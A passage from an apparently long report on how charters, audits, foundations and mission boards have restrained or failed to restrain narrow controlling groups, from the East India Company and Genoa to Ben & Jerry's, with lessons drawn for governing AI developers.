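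This dependence led to heavy lobbying. James Mill's *The History of British India* (1817) describes a parliamentary inquiry of 1695 into the company's payments to powerful people. Before the revolution of 1688 these payments had rarely exceeded £1,200 a year, but in 1693 they came to nearly £90,000. In 1698 Parliament gave the trade to a new company whose backers lent the government £2 million. The old company had offered only £700,000, though at half the interest rate. The two companies later merged and obtained extensions in 1730 and 1744 by giving the government money or lending it more on easy terms. In this period the expiry date mostly helped the Treasury charge for the monopoly and did little to improve how the company behaved.

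The company then became a ruler as well as a trader. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it took control of Bengal and, from 1765, collected the region's taxes. Its officials made fortunes, a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769–70, and by 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy. Parliament passed a series of acts that gradually took away the company's powers.

| Act | Occasion | What the company lost | What it kept |
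|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | It needed a £1.4 million loan | Freedom to set dividends until it repaid the loan; the choice of the first governor-general of Bengal | Its monopoly and daily management |
| 1784 | Scandal over its rule in India | The final say over government, war and revenue, which passed to a board of ministers | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1793 | Renewal | A small share of shipping space, for private merchants | Its monopoly, for 20 more years |
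| 1813 | Renewal | The monopoly on trade with India | The tea and China trade |
| 1833 | Renewal | The China monopoly and the right to trade at all | The administration of India |
| 1853 | Renewal | A fixed term, control of civil service appointments and a third of the seats on its board | Daily administration, until Parliament decided otherwise |

The Crown took over the company's remaining powers in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

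Parliament made its deepest changes to the East India Company's government in 1773, when the company needed money, and in 1784, after years of scandal. Neither act was an ordinary charter renewal, so the charter's expiry date alone can't explain why Parliament acted.

The act of 1773 also reduced the number of people who could hold the directors to account. Speculators had been splitting their shares among friends to create extra votes, so Parliament raised the holding a voter needed from £500 to £1,000. This took the vote away from more than 1,200 smaller shareholders.

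The government could also have captured the company. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed handing it to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents said he wanted its many well-paid jobs for his own allies, and the House of Lords rejected the bill after the king intervened. William Pitt's act of 1784 gave ministers control over policy but left most appointments to the directors. This division made it harder for either side to control both the company's policy and its patronage.

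Expiry dates did more to limit the company from 1793 onwards. Merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted a share of the trade, and they knew years in advance when to petition Parliament. A known expiry date makes it easier for scattered opponents to act together. It also means the privilege ends unless legislators vote to continue it. By 1833 the company had lost its entire trade in this way.

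But the people who gained most were organised British merchants with a lot of money at stake. The people of India suffered most from the company's rule and had no vote in Parliament. The act of 1833 guaranteed the shareholders a yearly dividend of 10.5%, funded by Indian taxpayers. On this evidence, an expiry date can limit a company's privileges if the company has strong rivals and the legislature is fairly independent of it. In England before 1773 and in the Dutch Republic in 1623, those conditions were missing, and renewal led to payments to the state or promises that the directors could evade.

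### Genoa's hired outsider

Twelfth-century Genoa tried a different safeguard, hiring a ruler from elsewhere. Elected consuls had governed the city, but two armed clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, fought over the consulship in 1164–69 and 1189–94. In 1194 the German emperor demanded Genoese ships for an invasion of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to cooperate under the existing system and threatened to set up a rival government. The emperor's agent then proposed a podestà, an outsider who would serve as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. Both clans accepted because each stood to gain from peace and the campaign. When the first podestà died in Sicily, the Genoese appointed another without asking the emperor and kept the office from then on.

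*Building a State* (Greif, 2012) describes the precautions Genoa took with its podestà, a governor hired from outside the city. A council with members from different parts of the city chose him, so that no clan could control the choice. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, buy property, do business or socialise with people in Genoa. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he had to pay any fines before leaving. He and his soldiers then had to stay away for several years.

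These rules helped keep the podestà honest, but they don't explain how one man could restrain two armed clans. Greif explains that the podestà could tip the balance between them. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has a strength of 3. He is too weak to make himself dictator, but if one clan attacks the other, he can join the defenders and raise their strength to 13. The attacker will probably lose, so it is better off keeping the peace.

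A clan might try to bribe the podestà to change sides. But once it had won, it would be much stronger than he was and could refuse to pay. He would expect this, so he would do better to earn his generous salary. Here the commitment problem helped to keep the peace, because it made the clan's promise of a bribe worthless.

Greif estimates from notaries' records that Genoa's long-distance trade grew under this system by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% over the previous three decades. The records are incomplete, and growth in trade around the Mediterranean may explain some of the increase. Still, the fighting stopped soon after the first podestà arrived, as we would expect if Greif's explanation is right.

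The balance was fragile. If one clan's strength grew from 10 to 14, the podestà and the other clan could no longer stop it with their combined 13. Nothing in the system made the clans disarm, and they went on fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and raising their sons to take revenge. As trade grew, control of the city also became more valuable. Families outside the old clans became wealthy and formed their own armed groups. By 1339 the podestà could no longer keep order, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

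Pisa's experience suggests that having a podestà achieved little without a balance of power. The city's first podestà, appointed in 1190, served on the emperor's behalf, and by 1199 the dominant clan controlled the office. Even in Genoa, the short term and the audit restrained only the podestà. Similar rules could keep a company's mission guardian honest without restraining founders or investors whose actual power was growing.

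### England's lenders after 1688

England had a single ruler to restrain. Its Stuart kings repeatedly forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of the Crown's debt. In 1688 a group of English politicians invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to invade, and James II fled. Over the following years, Parliament gained firm control over taxes and much more say over spending. A 1701 law also protected judges from dismissal by the Crown.

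Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these changes made the government's promises believable. A king now needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, and many members were lenders or had friends who were, so he could not easily refuse to repay. As evidence, they pointed out that government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% later in the decade and 3% by the 1730s.

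Critics question the timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688. The rates also moved with those in Holland, which suggests that wars and international conditions mattered a great deal. Gregory Clark (1996) found no clear break in the returns that private investors earned on land and other property, which should have fallen if the revolution had made property safer.

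The new rules may have had an effect despite the delay. England was at war with France for most of the years from 1689 to 1713, and wars make borrowing expensive. Lenders also feared that the Stuarts might return and refuse to pay William's debts. Without the reforms, the government may have had to pay even more, or been unable to borrow on such a scale. But the delay weakens the claim that lenders trusted the government as soon as its constitution changed.

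David Stasavage's explanation fits the timing better. He argues that borrowing became cheaper when the Whigs, the party closest to the government's lenders, were securely in power, as they were for decades after 1715. On this view, the new rules worked because people who wanted them enforced also held power. England's lenders had seats in Parliament, while the Dutch company's protesters had to petition a government full of their opponents.

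This accountability was still narrow. Only a small minority of English people could vote, and Parliament protected lenders far better than it protected most of its subjects or the people of Bengal. The slow fall in interest rates suggests that outsiders will not trust an AI developer's new charter until they have seen the company keep it when breaking it would have benefited the company.

### The limits of famous cases

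These five cases are famous partly because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often such bodies fall to a narrow group. A fair estimate would need a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended, such as every Italian city with an elected council in 1200.

Greif built his account of the podestà to explain Genoa, so Genoa's history cannot test it independently. Pisa provides a small test, but comparing many cities with similar offices would be more convincing. Puga and Trefler have records of council seats for 1261 to 1296, but almost no trading contracts survive from those years, so they cannot compare changes in the two over that period.

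States and trading companies also differ from each other. Dutch shareholders could sell their shares within days, an exit that Venetian commoners did not have because they could not sell their place in the city. The clans of Genoa fought with soldiers, while the Dutch directors mostly used delay and friends in government. The trading companies also ruled foreign territory by force and operated before modern securities law. A director who removed the books today would probably face a court order.

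## Statistical and experimental studies of elite control

Venice closed its council in 1297, and nobody can observe how the city would have fared if the motion had failed. To find out what a rule does, researchers need to compare places or organisations that have it with similar ones that do not. A fair comparison is hard to find because people choose their own rules. If companies with independent boards had fewer scandals, the boards might be the cause, or honest founders might be more willing to accept an independent board.

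Random assignment avoids this problem. If a lottery decides which villages face an audit, the audited villages and the rest will be alike on average, even in things nobody can measure, such as their leaders' honesty. With enough villages, any large difference later is probably an effect of the audits. Economists can't assign constitutions at random, so they rely on natural experiments such as European colonisation. Critics of these studies usually argue that the places were too different to compare, or that the data are poor.

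### Settlers, disease and institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) used deadly diseases as a natural experiment. Where Europeans could settle safely, as in Australia and New Zealand, they arrived in large numbers and demanded courts, elections and secure property. Malaria and yellow fever prevented large-scale settlement in much of West Africa, where 72% of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in its first year. Colonial powers were more likely to set up extractive institutions in such places and send the wealth home. Local elites often kept these institutions after independence. Guatemala, for example, brought back forced labour for its coffee growers and kept it until 1945.

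Comparing institutions directly with income would mislead, because rich countries can afford better courts. The three economists therefore used settlers' death rates as an instrument, a variable that shaped institutions but had no other effect on income today. They first estimated how much worse modern institutions were where death rates had been higher. Then they checked whether countries with worse predicted institutions were also poorer. Modern wealth cannot have caused deaths two centuries ago, so rich countries paying for better institutions could not explain any link they found.

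The sample covered 64 former colonies. The death rates came from records of soldiers, bishops and sailors, and modern institutions were scored from 0 to 10 on how safe property was from government seizure. Death rates alone accounted for 27% of the differences in this score. Each extra point multiplied income per person by about 2.6. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8, so on this estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

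The method fails if the diseases that killed settlers still make countries poor in some other way. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that this was unlikely, because adults who had grown up with malaria and yellow fever were largely immune. In Bengal, about 11 per 1,000 local troops died each year, compared with 70 to 170 per 1,000 British troops.

They also suggested two reasons why extraction might survive a change of rulers. Colonial powers often left daily government to a small local elite, and each member had a lot to gain by keeping the system. New rulers would also have to spend money and effort to build limits on their own power. Both reasons would apply to a small group that inherited control of a company, but the death rates do not test either.

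Albouy (2012), in a comment on the paper, pointed out that it assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. It also mixed the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers (many of them on campaign) in a way that favoured the theory. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between death rates and institutions was no longer robust.

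Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had thrown out all the data from Latin America and much of it from Africa, almost 60% of the sample, despite plenty of information about European deaths there. They also accused him of coding military campaigns inconsistently. When they limited the influence of extreme death rates, their results held even under severe versions of his criticisms.

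### The disputed border in Peru

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these difficulties. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a forced labour system that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities on one side of a boundary had to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines, while communities on the other side did not have to send any.

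Dell compared modern districts on either side of one stretch of this boundary in southern Peru, where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also showed no differences between the two sides. Households in the districts that had sent workers consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. If nothing else changed abruptly at the boundary, these differences are probably a legacy of the forced labour.

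Dell's explanation is that large landowners, a rival elite with no wish to enrich ordinary people, shielded them from an even more extractive state. Spain discouraged large estates where it wanted workers for the mines, so these landowners settled mostly outside the boundary. They had secure titles and political connections, and they lobbied successfully for roads that small farmers still use.

Two reanalyses have since cast doubt on this result, and one of them also covers the work on settlers. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, examined 30 well-known studies that link present conditions to distant history. Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so 64 countries provide much less evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. Conley and Kelly simulated pairs of maps that had realistic clusters but no connection to each other. A standard test that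 ignored the clusters found a link in 38% of the pairs, instead of the expected rate of about 5%.

Adding simple controls for location to the original studies raised the probability of finding such a strong link by chance from less than one in a thousand to one in four for settler deaths and modern institutions. For forced labour and household consumption in Peru, the probability rose from one in a thousand to about one in three. With the full method, only 2 of the 30 studies passed the usual test of statistical significance.

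Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of these effects, which may be real but too hard to separate from geography. Controls for location can also remove part of a real effect. If colonial powers gave most of one continent bad institutions, comparing only countries within that continent discards much of the evidence. Dell's finding on stunted growth, which Conley and Kelly did not retest, rests on many more observations than her finding on consumption.

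Abad and Maurer (2025) challenged Dell more directly in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*. They traced 500 indigenous settlements across Peru and found no clear boundary between communities that sent workers and those that did not. The two groups were intermingled, partly because colonial provinces moved with their people. Abad and Maurer argue that Dell put many communities in the wrong group because she classified whole provinces.

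Abad and Maurer found that forced labour caused serious harm at the time. The communities subjected to it lost more people during the first century, but their numbers recovered before independence. The study found no lasting difference after independence in population, land ownership, literacy, roads or the brightness of lights at night. The data compare only places within Peru, so they cannot rule out damage to the country as a whole.

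They think the system decayed because many people had reasons to undermine it. New Spanish settlers offered wages to attract workers. Some communities paid silver instead of sending men, and others refused outright. People could also escape the draft by moving, because a community's obligations did not apply to newcomers.

Other studies still find long-run effects. In *The Legacy of the Spanish Conquista in the Andes*, Huaroto and Gallego (2023) report more social unrest in the forced-labour area since the late eighteenth century. They also compare places across a boundary, so Abad and Maurer's criticism could undermine their result too. In *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, Agüero and Campanario (2023) find that the area had fallen further behind over the previous two decades, except among the youngest and poorest households, where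 government cash payments had closed the gap.

A company's founding rules therefore may not fix its behaviour for generations, for good or ill. Extractive rules may last when the people who benefit keep enforcing them, as in the model of persistent power, and may decay when workers can leave and rivals compete to hire them. AI researchers can leave for a rival, but most of the public that an AI developer promises to benefit cannot.

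### Rival families in Sierra Leone

Each chiefdom in Sierra Leone has a paramount chief, who must come from one of the families that British colonial authorities recognised as ruling families. Some chiefdoms have more of these families than others. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014) used this difference in *Chiefs* to study what happens when chiefs have fewer rivals.

In places with fewer ruling families, people had less education, less healthy children and fewer assets, and fewer of them worked outside farming. Insecure land rights may partly explain this, since people who could lose their land have less reason to improve it.

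People in these poorer chiefdoms nevertheless showed more respect for the chief's authority. They were also more likely to take part in local associations and public meetings, which outsiders often treat as signs of a healthy society. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that chiefs without serious rivals had captured these groups and shaped them to control villagers, who might otherwise have used them to hold the chiefs to account.

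There are other possible explanations. Villagers who depend on a chief may be afraid to criticise him to an interviewer, or a chief whose family has no challengers may keep the peace better and earn respect for it. But the worse schooling and health make it unlikely that people respected these chiefs because they governed well. A company's staff might also admire a chief executive who had escaped all control. Advisory committees are weak evidence that he is accountable if he chooses their members, as the Dutch East India Company's directors showed when they packed the committee that was supposed to watch them.

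The study also suggests that rivalry within an elite can help people outside it. Only members of privileged families can become chief, but ordinary villagers still seem to do better where more of these families compete. By analogy, founders, investors and trustees might restrain one another even if none of them represents the public, provided that each has power the others cannot take away and they do not join forces.

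This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Because the British did not assign ruling families at random, chiefdoms with many families may have differed from the others from the start. The study was not among the 30 that Conley and Kelly tested, but it also compares places and could have the same problem with neighbours. Genoa's history also shows that rivals with soldiers may fight instead of competing for office.

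### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

The best evidence on monitoring comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), an experiment on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for officials to tell a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. In other villages, he tried to get more residents involved in overseeing the work.

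To measure theft, engineers independently estimated the quantity and price of everything that went into each road. Olken compared their estimates with what the village said it had spent and treated the gap as missing money. This is a much better measure than asking people whether their leaders are corrupt, especially since the findings from Sierra Leone give reason to doubt their answers.

Making an audit certain cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points. On a road with an official cost of $100,000, about $8,000 less would go missing. The savings more than paid for the audits. Village participation had little effect on average, because it reduced missing wages but not missing materials.

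Olson's reasoning about small and large groups helps explain the difference. A worker who isn't paid knows it and can gain personally by complaining. If a road has too little gravel, everyone who uses it loses slightly, few people can tell, and each would rather someone else confront the village head. Olken found that participation reduced missing spending only where free-riding and elite capture were limited.

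How the villagers took part also mattered. According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, inviting more people to meetings had almost no effect on corruption. Comment forms reduced corruption only when schools handed them out, because this kept the forms away from local officials. A company that asked its staff to report broken safety promises could have the same problem if the reports went through the managers responsible for the breaches.

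Olken's study does not show that audits always work better than participation. The villagers had to judge building materials without engineering training, whereas an AI developer's researchers may understand its work better than any auditor. These researchers would still need a safe way to speak up and a reason to take the risk.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Indonesia's experiment covered individual construction projects, so it could not show what audits do over several years. Brazil provided a longer test from 2003, when its federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities that had already been audited with those that had not. The study covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt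 Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

In Brazil, an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is a relative reduction, so a municipality that would otherwise have had 50 corrupt acts would have about 46. In Indonesia, missing money fell by 8 percentage points of a road's whole cost. The studies also tested different things, since Olken's villages knew that auditors were coming, while Brazilian mayors had been through one audit and could only guess at the chance of another.

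Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out why corruption fell. They attribute most of the fall to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This conclusion relies on the model more heavily than the 8% figure does, but it matters for companies because the public cannot vote out a board. If the model is right, audits can work without elections as long as courts or prosecutors act on what the auditors find.

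The auditors' independence probably helped. Ferrali and Kim explain in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption* that Brazil recruits auditors on merit and sends them to a municipality for only two weeks, which gives local politicians little time to win them over. Earlier studies found no sign that the auditors altered their reports. Outside reviewers of an AI developer would need similar protection from the people they review.

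Ferrali and Kim also found that these audits helped to remove corrupt politicians from office but did much less to change the behaviour of corrupt officials lower down, even though the law allowed severe penalties. The only short-run improvement was in management practices, and it appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities and lasted four years. Similarly, replacing the chief executive of a captured company might leave the organisation's habits largely intact.

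Unlike the work on settlers and Peru, these findings do not depend on a disputed historical map, and random selection makes it unlikely that geography explains them. Guaranteed audits in Indonesia and repeated random audits in Brazil both reduced corruption, although the countries are very different. The effect in Brazil was modest, but monitoring by outsiders is still the best-supported remedy in this group of studies.

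### When elite capture costs little

Researchers can also overestimate how much harm elites do. *Does Elite Capture Matter* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) examines Indonesian programmes that gave benefits to poor households. It uses an experiment that varied how much influence local elites had over who received help, and data on several existing government programmes.

Leaders' relatives were more likely to benefit from some of the programmes. However, in an earlier version of the study, formal leaders and their relatives were at most about 8 percentage points more likely than other people to receive benefits, and they made up at most 15% of the population. In a village of 1,000 households, at most about 12 extra elite households would receive help. These families were only 9% richer than the rest on average, so much of the misdirected money still went to fairly poor people. Ending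 elite capture completely would have increased the programmes' benefit to welfare by less than 1%.

The favouritism appeared when officials handed out the benefits, not when communities drew up the lists of recipients. Taking the lists away from local leaders would therefore not have addressed it, and might have lost their knowledge of who was poor. Similarly, a company that keeps its founders out of every important decision could lose more by forgoing their expertise than it gains by preventing abuse.

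The findings of Alatas and her colleagues, who include Olken, are consistent with Olken's work on roads. Officials can steal a large share of a road budget, but a welfare programme that pays each household a limited sum gives them less to take. The damage from capture also depends on how much the elite's needs and aims differ from everyone else's. Control of a leading AI company could be worth billions to a few people who are already far richer than the public, so the reasons capture did so little damage in these villages mostly do not apply.

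### From villages to boardrooms

The audits in Indonesia and Brazil worked under governments that could demand records from local leaders and punish them. Company boards also answer to governments, but an AI developer can have more lawyers, money and technical knowledge than the office that supervises it. An audit that the board commissions, pays for and can keep secret differs from those in these studies.

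Engineers could also say how much gravel a road needed, but there is no agreed measure of how well a company serves humanity, and a board that drifted from its mission could pass any audit of its accounts. The results apply best to narrow promises that an outsider can check, such as whether the company completed a safety test before releasing a model or gave its trustees the documents they were entitled to see.

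Averages are also less useful for AI companies than for municipalities. A small fall in corruption across nearly 2,000 municipalities is worth having even if some mayors keep stealing. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and one bad decision at one of them could outweigh many good decisions elsewhere, so a remedy that works slightly better than nothing on average may not be enough.

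The largest gap in this evidence concerns change over time. Olken followed road projects, and the Brazilian study covered several years, so neither shows whether leaders eventually learn to evade or befriend their auditors. The studies that span centuries have drawn the most serious doubts about their results. No experiment has tested whether a board, trust or charity can stay independent for decades.

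## The record of companies controlled by foundations, trusts and mission boards

Many foundations have controlled companies for decades. The largest group is in Denmark, where founders often give their shares to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a company. The founder cannot take the shares back. The foundation has no owners, and its board usually picks its own new members.

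### Denmark's industrial foundations

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and later left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 77% of the votes but only about 28% of the shares. Denmark has more than a thousand such foundations, most of them small. The United States has few, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops a private foundation from holding more than a fifth of a business.

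*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundation control performed no worse than others. In theory they should do badly, because the foundation's directors get no share of the profits and no investor can vote them out or buy them out. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-controlled companies also changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

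Companies often disappear because another company buys them, so a foundation that refuses to sell makes its company more likely to survive. Founders also tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well. The studies measure profit, debt and survival, and a company could do well on all three while ignoring the purposes in its foundation's charter.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen scored more than a hundred foundation-owned companies on "managerial distance", a measure of how separate the foundation is from the company, including whether the same people sit on both boards. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate foundation board judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, whereas people who sit on both boards are judging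 their own work. Success could also cause the distance, since a successful company can more easily afford two sets of directors.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it can use its votes in Novo Nordisk. By October 2025 the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its shares had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to overhaul the company's board faster than the directors would accept, so the chair and six other directors stepped down. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, also became the company's chair.

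This episode is evidence against the prediction that a self-perpetuating board will gradually leave the real decisions to executives. But the foundation was protecting its own income, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if a product were profitable and harmful. The foundation also put one man at the head of both boards, reducing the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful.

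### Public supervision and employee directors

The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises Danish foundations. A foundation's board needs official consent to change the foundation's charter or to take an extraordinary step that could endanger its purpose. The authority can remove board members who neglect their duties. Founders and their close relatives cannot form a majority of the board without the authority's permission.

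The authority checks whether a board obeys the law and the charter, but a board can do both and still use its power poorly. Denmark also depends on a few foundation-controlled companies for a noticeable part of its tax revenue, which could tempt its government to supervise them less strictly. The Dutch States General faced a stronger version of this temptation and stopped pressing the East India Company when they needed its help.

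Employees provide another check. In all but small Danish companies, they may elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, so they can fill about a third of the board. These directors cannot outvote the ones the foundation chooses, but they make it harder for executives to control what the board hears.

The best evidence on employee directors comes from Germany. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a 1994 reform that freed many new corporations from having to give employees a third of board seats but kept the requirement for older ones. Employee directors did not raise wages or reduce profits, and companies that had them invested somewhat more. A third of the seats apparently did not let employees run a company for their own benefit, but it did not give them much influence either. Employees of an AI developer might vote differently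 because many of them own valuable shares.

### Hershey and a candidate for governor

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that supports a boarding school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, for poor children. The trustees choose their own successors, and the state's attorney general supervises them on the public's behalf.

By 2002 the trust had more than half its money in Hershey shares, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. In July the public learned that the trustees planned to sell control of the company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Workers and townspeople protested, fearing that a buyer would close local factories. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale, although his office had reportedly encouraged the trustees to diversify. In September the court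 temporarily blocked a sale, and the trustees soon abandoned the plan, rejecting an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. The share price fell to $65.

Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, compared Hershey's share price with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. News of the sale raised the price by over 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The attorney general's intervention therefore made the school poorer, although he was supposed to protect its interests.

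The estimate rests on investors' judgement over a few days and counts only shareholders. It leaves out what the town would have suffered if it had lost its factories. Milton Hershey had also built the town around the factory, so Fisher could argue that he was defending the founder's wishes. Still, the workers and neighbours, who were voters with a lot to lose, clearly had more influence than future pupils, who were children and did not yet know that they would need the school.

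Fisher lost the election, but Pennsylvania passed a law that made it harder for the trust to sell control. A former attorney general, LeRoy Zimmerman, later chaired the trust's board. In 2016, after complaints about trustees' pay and conflicts of interest, the attorney general's office reached an agreement with the trust that capped their pay and limited their service to ten years. The same office had given way to local politics in the earlier dispute over selling control. Having two enforcers who answer to different voters would reduce the risk of local politics swaying enforcement, and OpenAI's Foundation answers to two attorneys general.

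### Missions that pay and missions that cost money

The trustees at Hershey were arguing about how best to make money for a school, and nobody claimed that selling chocolate conflicted with educating children. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes "income-generating" companies, which a nonprofit controls for income, from "socially-oriented" companies, which it controls in order to change how the business behaves.

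Suppose a company could earn an extra 100 from a product that harms the public. If the company sold the product, an income-generating foundation with a quarter of the shares would have up to 25 more for its good causes. A socially-oriented foundation with the same stake should tell the company not to sell it, which would cost the other shareholders up to 75.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, make this difference central to their argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They place Hershey and Novo Nordisk on the income-generating side. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's four purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and wider scientific and humanitarian work. The foundation provides stability by keeping control of the board. Its other three purposes require a steady flow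 of money from the company, which outside investors also want.

Some companies with a strong public purpose avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. The founding family of Patagonia, the clothing company, gave all its voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but does not control the company, while a separate body holds 93% of the votes. This separates the people who direct the company from those who spend its profits. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power would struggle to copy either company.

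OpenAI's Foundation has features of both types that Eldar and Ørberg describe. Its mission comes first on safety matters, but the Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so holding back a profitable model would reduce what it could give away. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, which leaves little separation between the two boards.

The Danish record is therefore good evidence that a self-perpetuating board can look after a business for generations, but much weaker evidence that it will give up profit for the public. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that sold shares to investors and gave self-appointed guardians a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

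### Ben & Jerry's: the agreement and the quiet years

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it as a business that supported progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

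Unilever controlled the company's finances and chose the chief executive, who ran daily operations. A board of eleven was responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand. Unilever filled two of the seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of the nine. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in a way that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with its integrity.

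The guardians therefore had a veto over the use of the name but no staff or budget of their own. Every employee reported, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan. Independent directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not. The company kept releasing flavours in support of political causes, which probably suited Unilever too, since the brand's politics helped sell ice cream.

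### The licence dispute and the end of the old board

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and not renew its Israeli licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Its board, led by Anuradha Mittal, had pushed for the decision over Unilever's objections. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that promise. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbade the licensee, Avi Zinger, to refuse sales in the settlements while selling in Israel, so Ben & Jerry's could not leave the West Bank without also leaving Israel.

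Unilever then faced lawsuits, criticism from US senators, and sales of its shares and bonds by at least half a dozen American states. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose licence was about to end, and gave him permanent ownership of the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued, and in December 2022 Unilever settled. Under the amended settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond growers. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking these promises and censoring the board's statements on Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

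Unilever meanwhile spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, completing the split in December 2025. As Ben & Jerry's new parent, Magnum changed its subsidiary's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced Mittal and two colleagues to leave at once. Others resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

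The old directors sued, but on 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The court acknowledged a tension between the powers the agreement gave the board and the limits it set on going to court, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

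Under the 2000 agreement, Ben & Jerry's could obtain court orders to stop breaches. But this right belonged to the company, and the party most likely to break the agreement was the company's owner. The guardians therefore had a mandate but no dependable way to defend it, which is an example of the commitment problem.

The judge did let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly. The company replied that it was following the merger agreement. The new directors' experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech does not suggest that Magnum wants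 to abolish the social mission, though a disagreement between them and Magnum will be a better test.

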